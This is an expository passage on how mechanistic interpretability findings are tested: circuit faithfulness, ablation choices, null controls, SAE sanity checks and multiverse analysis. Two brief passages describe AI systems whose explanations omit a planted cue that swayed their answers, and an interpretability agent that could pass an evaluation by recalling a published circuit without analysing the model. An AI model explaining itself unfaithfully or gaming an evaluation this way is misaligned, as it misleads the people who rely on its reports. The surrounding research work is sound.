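| IOI (GPT-2 small) | Name the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
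| Docstring (four-layer model) | Give the next argument in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Conflicting |

The docstring entry is "conflicting" because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, while its appendix reports that the circuit failed the minimality test and that fewer than half of its connections had a significant effect. The failures on preserved behaviour were by wide margins. The IOI circuit beat the model on 24% of inputs, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%.

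The hard-coded circuits did better largely because they were built with Tracr. This compiler turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly which connections the program uses. Running the circuit alone gives the same output as running the whole model. The test for preserved behaviour did not apply because there were no differences to count. These results are a useful check that the tests accept correct circuits, but they do not show that trained models contain circuits this clean.

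Shi and colleagues suggest that the trained circuits may have performed poorly because each was only a small part of its model. After the IOI work, Redwood Research suspected that most language model behaviours come from large numbers of heuristics spread across many components. If so, any small circuit will be incomplete.

The four trained circuits did much better on a weaker test, in which Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits from the same models. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the full model, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% as large as the full model. The trained circuits are clearly not arbitrary, but they do contain unnecessary parts. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or about 50% of the greater-than circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.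 Researchers have since used a different kind of baseline, in which they run analyses on random networks that have no learned mechanism to find.

In the tests of necessity, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. But for the IOI and greater-than tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

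### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores also depend heavily on the ablation method. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then recomputed the faithfulness of the IOI circuit while varying the choices that Wang and colleagues had made:

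- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations with ones from a single altered prompt, instead of an average, lowered it.
- Ignoring the token positions specified in the circuit also lowered it.
- Using more prompts to compute the average activations raised it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name higher. The version that best matched the original hypothesis ablated connections at specific token positions, and its median score was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less, or included different connections, if they had started with another method.

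A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure for the IOI circuit too. Averaging also hides failures that cancel out. Miller and colleagues found large variation between individual prompts, including a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples.

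Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers ablate connections if they specify a circuit by its connections, and take token positions into account when ablating if the circuit specifies them. In other cases, different ablations test different claims. For example, one connection in Tracr-P supplies only the position of each token. Replacing its activation with one from another input preserves the positions, which are the same for every input, so the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zeros erases the positions, so the connection looks essential. Even when researchers know the program exactly, the "true" circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

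One comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits judged them against a circuit defined by replacing activations with zeros, although the methods themselves used activations copied from other inputs. This mismatch made all three appear to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a matching definition and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

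The IOI researchers had run into a similar problem. In an early version of their work, they replaced activations with averages over ordinary IOI prompts. Redwood Research explains that these averages still indicated that a name was repeated, but not which one. Ablating the heads that detect the repetition therefore had little effect, and the heads looked unimportant. Averaging over sentences with three different names revealed their role. Later research has varied such choices much more widely, and one study repeated an analysis under 15,840 settings.

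### Matching every step

Faithfulness scores and causal scrubbing both judge an explanation by the model's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that each intermediate step should match too. They split the model and the explanation into the same number of steps and define two translations for each step. The function α turns the model's activations into the terms of the explanation, much as a probe would, and γ turns those terms back into activations. They then propose four axioms, each of which must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs:

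| Axiom | What must match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The model's state after its first i steps, translated by α, and the explanation's state after its first i steps |
| Component equivalence | The model's translated state after step i, and the result of applying the explanation's step i to the model's translated state just before it |
| Prefix replaceability | The model's final output, with and without the explanation standing in for the first i steps |
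| Component replaceability | The model's final output, with and without the explanation standing in for step i alone |

Checking each step alone is not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to half of them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The model receives a list of conditions such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂" and outputs whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all, with 99.76% accuracy. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer test them against possible assignments, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

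They described the neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron is active if any of a fixed set of assignments satisfies the formula. The complex description uses decision trees, which can express more complicated rules. These are the upper 95% confidence bounds on the error rates:

| Description | Neuron states wrong | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

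The simple description predicts the final answer better but describes the neurons less accurately, so a researcher who tested only the output would choose the simple description. The error rates for neuron states are high partly because an input counts as wrong if the description is wrong about even one of the 34 neurons.

The axioms still leave researchers with choices that affect the result. To translate the explanation back into activations, Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to 2, although they counted any value above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, substituting the explanation changed up to 24.9% of outputs for the decision trees and 13.5% for the simple description. They also tested an existing explanation of a model that does modular addition (the arithmetic of remainders). The explanation matched perfectly when they treated internal states as equal if they had the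 same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error bound for the second step was 100%. They acknowledge that defining equality by the effect on later steps limits how well the axioms can test internal behaviour.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Researchers test an algorithm's faithfulness by making corresponding interventions in the algorithm and the network and comparing the effects. Palumbo and colleagues object that the usual measure does not directly check whether the internal representations match.

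### Wrong hypotheses that pass

A circuit that passes an intervention test accounts for a measured share of one behaviour, on the tested prompts and with the chosen replacement. Passing is meaningful because most random circuits would fail. But the explanation can still be wrong or incomplete, and Redwood Research described several ways this can happen.

If two features always occur together in the dataset, they allow the same replacements, and causal scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects. In ordinary IOI prompts, for example, the repeated name is also always the subject of the final clause.

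Leaving a component out of a hypothesis can also improve its score. If a hypothesis omits the negative name movers, causal scrubbing replaces their activations with random ones, so they no longer suppress the right answer. The rest of the circuit then appears to explain more than it does. Something similar may explain why the smaller IOI circuit seemed more faithful than the full one. Redwood Research suggested exposing such omissions by letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most.

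A circuit that scores well on one kind of prompt may not score well on others. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually find a circuit using a single narrow prompt format, although the model can handle many. On a different format, the model might use the same components, use them differently or use entirely different ones.

Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing causal scrubbing, partly because of the low scores. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and that researchers should instead judge their techniques by performance on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that tests similar to causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of several tiny models, including ones that do modular arithmetic. Both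 views fit the results from Shi and colleagues, where the only passes came from hard-coded and very small models.

The IOI circuit is now so well known that an AI agent being tested on its ability to find circuits could propose the published one from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads and what they do, though it wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. A circuit recalled this way would get the same scores as before, even if the agent had not analysed the model at all.

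## Controls where there is nothing to find

A positive result is informative only if the same analysis would rarely produce one when there is nothing to find. Researchers can check this with a *null control*, in which they repeat the analysis either on a system that lacks the claimed mechanism or after scrambling whatever identifies the mechanism.

The best-known example comes from neuroscience. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels, or small volumes of the scan, for greater activity while a photograph was showing. Sixteen voxels, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity, passed a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000,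 which should produce about eight by chance alone. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold.

The mistake was common and easy to fix. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that only 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made the correction. They also warned that the correction does not address other statistical errors.

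### Randomised networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They gave it random weights instead of trained ones, so it could not have learned anything about sentiment. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found the directions along which these averages varied most. Some of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (p < 0.05). A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

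The correlations repeat the salmon mistake of not correcting for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues left out the correction on purpose and do not expect the correlations to survive it. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because a random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. Its activations therefore carry information about which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" predict sentiment. Sentiment is probably decodable from the random network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes it.

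To catch this second mistake, Méloux and colleagues compare the trained network with randomised copies instead of with guessing. The researcher runs the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

Even 20 randomised networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, if the trained network beats them all.

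They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but did not significantly beat probes on the randomised networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the randomised networks only at the middle layers. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another small language model. For this task, they kept the trained embeddings, the model's initial encoding of each token, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while adding the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%. The trained layers therefore add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would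 suggest.

The probe's accuracy is not evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though it may, because the researchers got similar accuracy without any training.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests.
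- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly, for example because the researcher considered only single directions.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: the researcher measures one thing, such as whether a property is decodable, and reports another, such as that the network computes it.

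The BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null controls can deal with much of the mismatch. Neither solves non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deepest problem. A circuit can outperform every randomised network and still be one of many that explain the behaviour equally well.

### Sparse autoencoders on random models

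Experiments on randomised networks also cast doubt on how researchers evaluate SAEs. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To score each description, the researchers tested whether a language model could use it to tell which highlighted words had activated the feature.

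The scores for trained and random models were often similar. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word's usual encoding, so the scoring method can at least detect a complete lack of structure. The random models may have scored similarly to the trained ones because they passed on structure already present in the text.

The features themselves were different. In random models, they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features should. A description such as "active on the word *however*" can be accurate and score well without revealing anything about what the model learned. Earlier studies had found clear gaps between trained and random models, but they examined one-layer language models and models that play chess.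 Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models than in their largest.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. The researchers fixed one of these at random values, or kept the directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on the accuracy of feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well individual features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They also did as well on a causal test, making targeted edits to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

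The comparison shows that the usual scores cannot confirm that an SAE has found the model's real features. It doesn't show that training finds nothing useful, because these SAEs were still partly trained. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

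### Removing one variable

A random network lacks everything that training produces, so it is a crude control for a claim about one specific piece of information. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a stricter standard under which researchers would pair every favourable statistic with a control that goes through the same procedure and matches the original as closely as possible, but contains nothing that identifies the variable in question. They would also report any remaining mismatches and count only the excess over the control as evidence.

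Eftekharizadeh applied this standard to self-explanation. When a model explains an answer it has already given, it might draw on whatever caused the answer, or it might construct a plausible reason from the answer alone. To test this, Eftekharizadeh created answers with a known cause by adding a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)". The cue, in which X was always wrong, raised the rate of choosing X by 68 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 64 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65 for Qwen3-8B.

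Eftekharizadeh then fixed the answer at X and asked the model why it chose X. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B mentioned the expert in fewer than 2% of their explanations, and Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4%. Because a model can use a cue without mentioning it, Eftekharizadeh also looked for three signs of the cue's influence inside the model, by comparing prompts in which the expert named X with prompts in which the expert named a different wrong option.

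*Attribution* looks for a few components that account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation. The top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as randomly chosen ones. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh set in advance. The effect was also too small relative to its spread. Some components matter for writing any fluent text, so they can rank highly even if they carry no information about the cue.

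*Transport* is activation patching from the run that produced the answer into the run that explains it. This shifted the model's predictions for the first word of the explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. However, activations from a run with the other cue shifted them by 0.189. Eftekharizadeh splits such an effect into two parts:

generic part = (effect with other cue + effect with same cue) / 2 = 0.1915

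specific part = (effect with other cue − effect with same cue) / 2 = −0.0025

Almost all of the effect was generic. It came from an alignment error, which had pasted activations for the cue's words onto other words. After Eftekharizadeh fixed this, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022. An expert who recommended a nonexistent option produced a much larger generic effect, but still no detectable specific effect.

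Eftekharizadeh dropped attribution and transport at this stage after testing them only on small development samples. The evidence against them is therefore weaker than for recoverability, which Eftekharizadeh tested on held-out questions in all three models.

### The scrambled-label test

Recoverability here means that the cue is decodable. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activation h on question i with cue c as

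h = α(i) + β(c) + error,

where α depends on the question and β on the option that the cue names. Subtracting two runs of the same question cancels α, so the differences reveal a direction from each option to each other option. These directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in the differences on held-out questions.

Two interventions then tested whether the explanation depends on the direction v. The first erased the activation's component along v:

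h ← h − (h · v)v.

The second intervention replaced that component with its value from the run with the other cue. Each intervention had two controls. One was a random direction that matched the overall pattern of variation in the activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure, run after Eftekharizadeh had randomly relabelled the options in each training question.

Passing required the cue direction to have a measurable effect and the control to reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The control's effect also had to be small in absolute terms, which it was in every model. In the table, 100% is the effect of actually changing the cue.

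| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% | −0.02% | No measurable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001% | 0.01% | Negligible effect; fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | 0.00% | Scrambled labels reproduce most of the effect; fails |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | −0.06% | 0.05% | Passes on replacement only |

Llama-3.2-3B gave the strongest result. Erasing the cue direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing the matched random direction with each of three random seeds. But erasing directions derived from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. These directions removed about as much of the activation as the cue direction did, so the size of the edit does not explain why the result failed this control. A researcher who had used only the random direction as a control would probably have reported that the model uses the cue when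 it explains its answer.

Llama-3.2-1B met the standard when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component, but the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the edit along the random one. This is hard to avoid, because the component along a direction that tracks the cue will naturally differ more between runs with different cues. The scrambled directions produced 16% to 23% of the cue's effect with edits a little over a third of the size. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, scrambled edits of equal size would have produced roughly half the cue's effect, which is about the limit.

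A second problem affects this pass and every other result in the experiment. Changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain, so the model might be responding to that disagreement rather than to the particular option named. Eftekharizadeh reported both problems with the pass and did not change the criterion.

### Random directions and scrambled labels

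The two controls gave different results for Llama-3.2-3B because their directions are produced differently. A random direction, even one that matches the overall spread of the activations, has no special connection to what happens when the cue changes. A direction from scrambled labels is computed from the same differences between runs as the real one, so it can retain whatever those differences have in common, such as a general response to any change in the named option. Beating a random direction shows only that the fitted direction has more effect than a typical one.

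Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found a similar problem with steering. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. In three models, a prompt that asked for one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's. But the vectors moved both scores in the same way, and sometimes produced identical answers. The part they shared was mostly a general request to apply some ethical framework, and the part that distinguished them made up only 5–8% of their squared length.

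A random vector contains no such request, so comparing against one could not have exposed the problem. Xu and Sun instead used each framework's vector as the control for the other. Some vectors can pass this test, since those for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone pushed the text in opposite directions.

Scrambling labels may not remove enough of the original signal. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a direction for making Qwen3-14B less sycophantic from pairs of contrasting examples, then scrambled it by randomly swapping the examples within pairs. About a quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular), whereas almost all random directions stayed within 0.03 of zero. Only 4 of the 320 scrambled directions had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.8, so they may have worked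 so well because they were close to the original.

Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels differently and did not report cosines, so some of the 61% to 76% could come from this kind of leftover similarity. Erasing a direction also erases its opposite, so a scrambled direction that pointed the other way would count as similar too. The result still fails the standard, but it is weaker evidence that the cue direction has no specific role. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with the test result, which requires no further runs of the model.

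### Limits of passing and failing

In this experiment, attribution, transport and recoverability could all give positive results even if the model didn't use the cue. Attribution can pick out components that matter for all fluent text, transport can change the output because almost any foreign activation disturbs it, and the cue is easy to decode because it appears in the prompt. Agreement between the methods is weak evidence when each would probably have given a positive result anyway. The link between decoding and influence can also be weak. The cue was about equally decodable in the two Llama models, but it changed the smaller model's answers less than half as often as the larger model's.

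A failed control shows only that the claim is not established. Eftekharizadeh edited one direction at one position, in an early layer chosen because the cue was easiest to decode there. The cue was still in the prompt during the explanation, so the model could have used it directly, without the edited position. Changing the cue altered the model's predictions for the explanation, but the edits reproduced less than 0.3% of that change. Nearly all of the cue's influence must therefore have bypassed the edits. The experiment cannot separate the influence of the named option from that of the expert's agreement with the answer.

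Passing a control is also limited evidence, because each control excludes only one alternative. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 for its steering directions and close to zero for three controls: random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels, and random directions that disrupted unrelated prompts by the same amount. The shuffled-label average could be misleading, because directions similar to the original and directions opposed to it would cancel out. The paper cautions that a direction can pass all three tests without being the only one through which the model represents the behaviour.

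## Repeating one analysis with different reasonable choices

Two careful researchers can study the same model with the same tool but choose different settings. A *multiverse analysis* measures how much such choices affect the conclusions. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs the analysis with every combination of options (each called a *specification*), and compares the results.

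Steegen and colleagues introduced the method in psychology in 2016, and researchers still disagree about its purpose. According to *IPMAN* (2026), some use it to find out which choices change the result, while others want a joint inference from all the specifications. In either case, researchers need to justify the options they include. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's criticism that most multiverse analyses do not do this, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) argues that a good multiverse need not be as large as possible. Including an unreasonable option can create disagreements that competent researchers would never have.

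### Many explanations of one small network

There is a theoretical reason to expect disagreement. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the field's own criteria. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An algorithm can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

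They searched in two directions:

- *Circuit first*: They ran every possible subnetwork alone and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each one, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each.
- *Algorithm first*: They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A match was perfect if copying those neurons' activations from one input to another always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

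That makes about 45,700 explanations for a network with seven neurons besides its inputs. Some are nearly the same, so the total overstates the variety. In a similar network, one circuit had 24 interpretations, and several pairs differed only in the gate assigned to the output neuron. But near-duplicates don't explain why two different algorithms both matched perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can search a language model this way, so the number of explanations that would fit a behaviour of GPT-2 small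 is unknown.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that when many explanations fit equally well, researchers who choose a different dataset or algorithm can arrive at a different explanation. For probes, the paper attributes this mainly to *underspecification*, where many predictive models fit the same data, and restricting the permitted explanations can help. For circuit methods, it attributes this mainly to *overdetermination*, where there are redundant pathways, and more targeted interventions can help.

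Small samples and noisy approximations can also make results unstable, so instability alone does not prove that several explanations fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* and measure the instability in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They redrew the prompts at random 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. The circuits' overlap averaged 56% on the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

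Changing the settings could have a larger effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on the greater-than task, changing two settings turned a circuit of 28 connections into one of 10. The two circuits shared about three connections, an overlap of 8.6%. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so there was no reason to prefer either for its accuracy.

### A multiverse of 15,840 specifications

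In *Explanation Multiplicity*, published in August 2026, Ajay Pravin Mahale applied the full multiverse design to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the analysis plan before the main run. There were seven choices:

| Choice | Options | Flip rate if everyone uses the same option |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
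| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used to find the circuit | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that determines circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt, for ablations that need one | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

These options gave 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed inside the software library, and Mahale deliberately left the crash unfixed, so 15,840 remained. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The main version of the statement gives the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

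The *flip rate* is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to claim c. Suppose that ten specifications produce six claims of "early", three of "late" and one of "middle". Then F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.6, so 60% of pairs disagree.

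Mahale calls the most common claim *filable* if its share of the specifications is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. In the example, its share is 60%, so it fails at a tolerance of 20%, which requires 80%. If nine of the ten specifications had led to "early", that claim would pass at a tolerance of 10% or 20% but not at 5%.

In the actual study, the flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine claims. The most common claim, that the circuit is distributed and mainly in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of results, so it failed at every tolerance Mahale considered. The second most common, that the circuit is sparse and mainly in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%. Even the vaguest statement, which had only two possible versions, flipped on 39.5% of pairs. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

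The last column of the table shows how much a standards body could lower the flip rate by fixing one choice for everyone. Fixing the metric lowered it the most, but only to 59.4%, and fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

### The effect of circuit size

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Every circuit with 10,000 connections produced the same claim, which, judging from the counts, was the most common one, "distributed, early". These circuits make up about two-thirds of the support for that claim. The two most common claims contradict each other about the layers, but they mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. Size also limits the overlap, since a circuit of 10 connections can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%.

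When Mahale compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 42.3%, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. Without the adjustment for size, the random circuits had seemed more stable, at 67.7%, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP and therefore always leads to the same claim.

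The 27.5% figure gives every pair equal weight, so the sizes with the most circuits dominate it. A third of the circuits had exactly 10 connections, and pairs of these account for about 87% of the disagreements. The smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. If two circuits barely perform the task, their disagreement about layers is weak evidence that two good explanations would conflict.

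The results for medium-sized circuits are more worrying. Claims flipped on 51% of pairs at 1,000 connections and 57% at 2,000, although only 692 circuits were in these two groups combined. Accuracy rose with size, reaching 95% for the largest circuits. No claims flipped among circuits of 5,000 or of 10,000 connections, but circuits that large may not be very useful as explanations.

### Limits of the study

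The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

About half of the specifications produced no claim. Comprehensiveness lost only 0.3% of its specifications, while the other three metrics lost between 63% and 78%. Comprehensiveness therefore made up 52% of the final results instead of the planned 25%. A different threshold rule could have produced a different flip rate.

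Mahale also designed the program that turns circuits into claims. Different cut-offs for the size categories gave flip rates between 70% and 77%, so the exact cut-offs matter little. Leaving size out of the claim lowered the rate to 57.3%. These claims cover only a circuit's location and size. A claim about what the components do, such as copying a name, might be more or less stable.

All the search methods belonged to one family, which uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of each connection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared a method from this family with ACDC, a slower method that tests connections by ablating them. On a copying task in the larger models studied, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while gradient-based circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. So some of the disagreement Mahale found may come from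 weak search methods rather than from the model. Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible options, but adding options that mostly agree with one another would lower the rate.

### Different circuits, same computation

Makou and colleagues also raise the objection to the study that Mahale considers strongest. If a search can return any of several circuits that perform the same computation, the flip rate may only reflect which circuit the search happened to return.

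In one copying task, a model sees a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and must predict D. Researchers built versions of the task from words of different frequencies and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, circuits for different frequencies overlapped by 37% on average. This could be read as evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

However, the circuits were largely interchangeable. Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one frequency band to a shared core. This improved accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on the original band. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

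To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. In these models, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Mahale's reply to the objection is that the IOI circuits did not behave alike. Two circuits agreed on average about whether a prompt was answered correctly in 60.3% of cases, but much of this could be chance. If two circuits are each right on 70% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, and so agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

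κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The IOI circuits scored 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

The kappa score shows that the circuits fail on different prompts, but this doesn't establish that they use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits performed near chance, so their answers would hardly correlate whatever mechanisms they used. The largest circuits made few errors, and two imperfect copies of one mechanism could make those errors on different prompts.

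The same correction for chance agreement weakens part of the case on the other side. Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models, but circuits with their average accuracies of 88–96% would agree on roughly 79–92% by chance. The transfer tests are much better evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. Mahale does not report an equivalent test for IOI.

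Both studies could be right, because Makou and colleagues mostly kept the search settings fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the settings. Circuits found by one procedure may be interchangeable even if circuits found by different procedures are not.

### Choosing between circuits

A researcher who keeps the most faithful of several candidate circuits may not be keeping the one that best matches the model on new prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits for four tasks, including IOI. Depending on the search method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched fewer of the model's answers on new prompts in 13.2–24.4% of pairs.

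The ablation method mattered too. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of edited greater-than circuits, the score favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of cases if they replaced activations with those from other prompts, and in 53.4% if they replaced them with zeros. However, their test of which circuit was better also relied on ablation with activations from other prompts, which gives that method an advantage. The study therefore partly compares one imperfect measure with another.

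Analysts may not always need to choose one explanation. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out, someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept several, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. Several explanations are harder to accept when someone files a statement that the early layers are responsible for a decision, but an equally careful analyst would have named the late layers.

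In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas proposes changing the models instead. Developers would add constraints during training, such as a penalty for abrupt changes in output, to make a model's internals less arbitrary. Srinivas has evidence that this works for gradient-based explanations, but which constraints would work for internal features is an open question.

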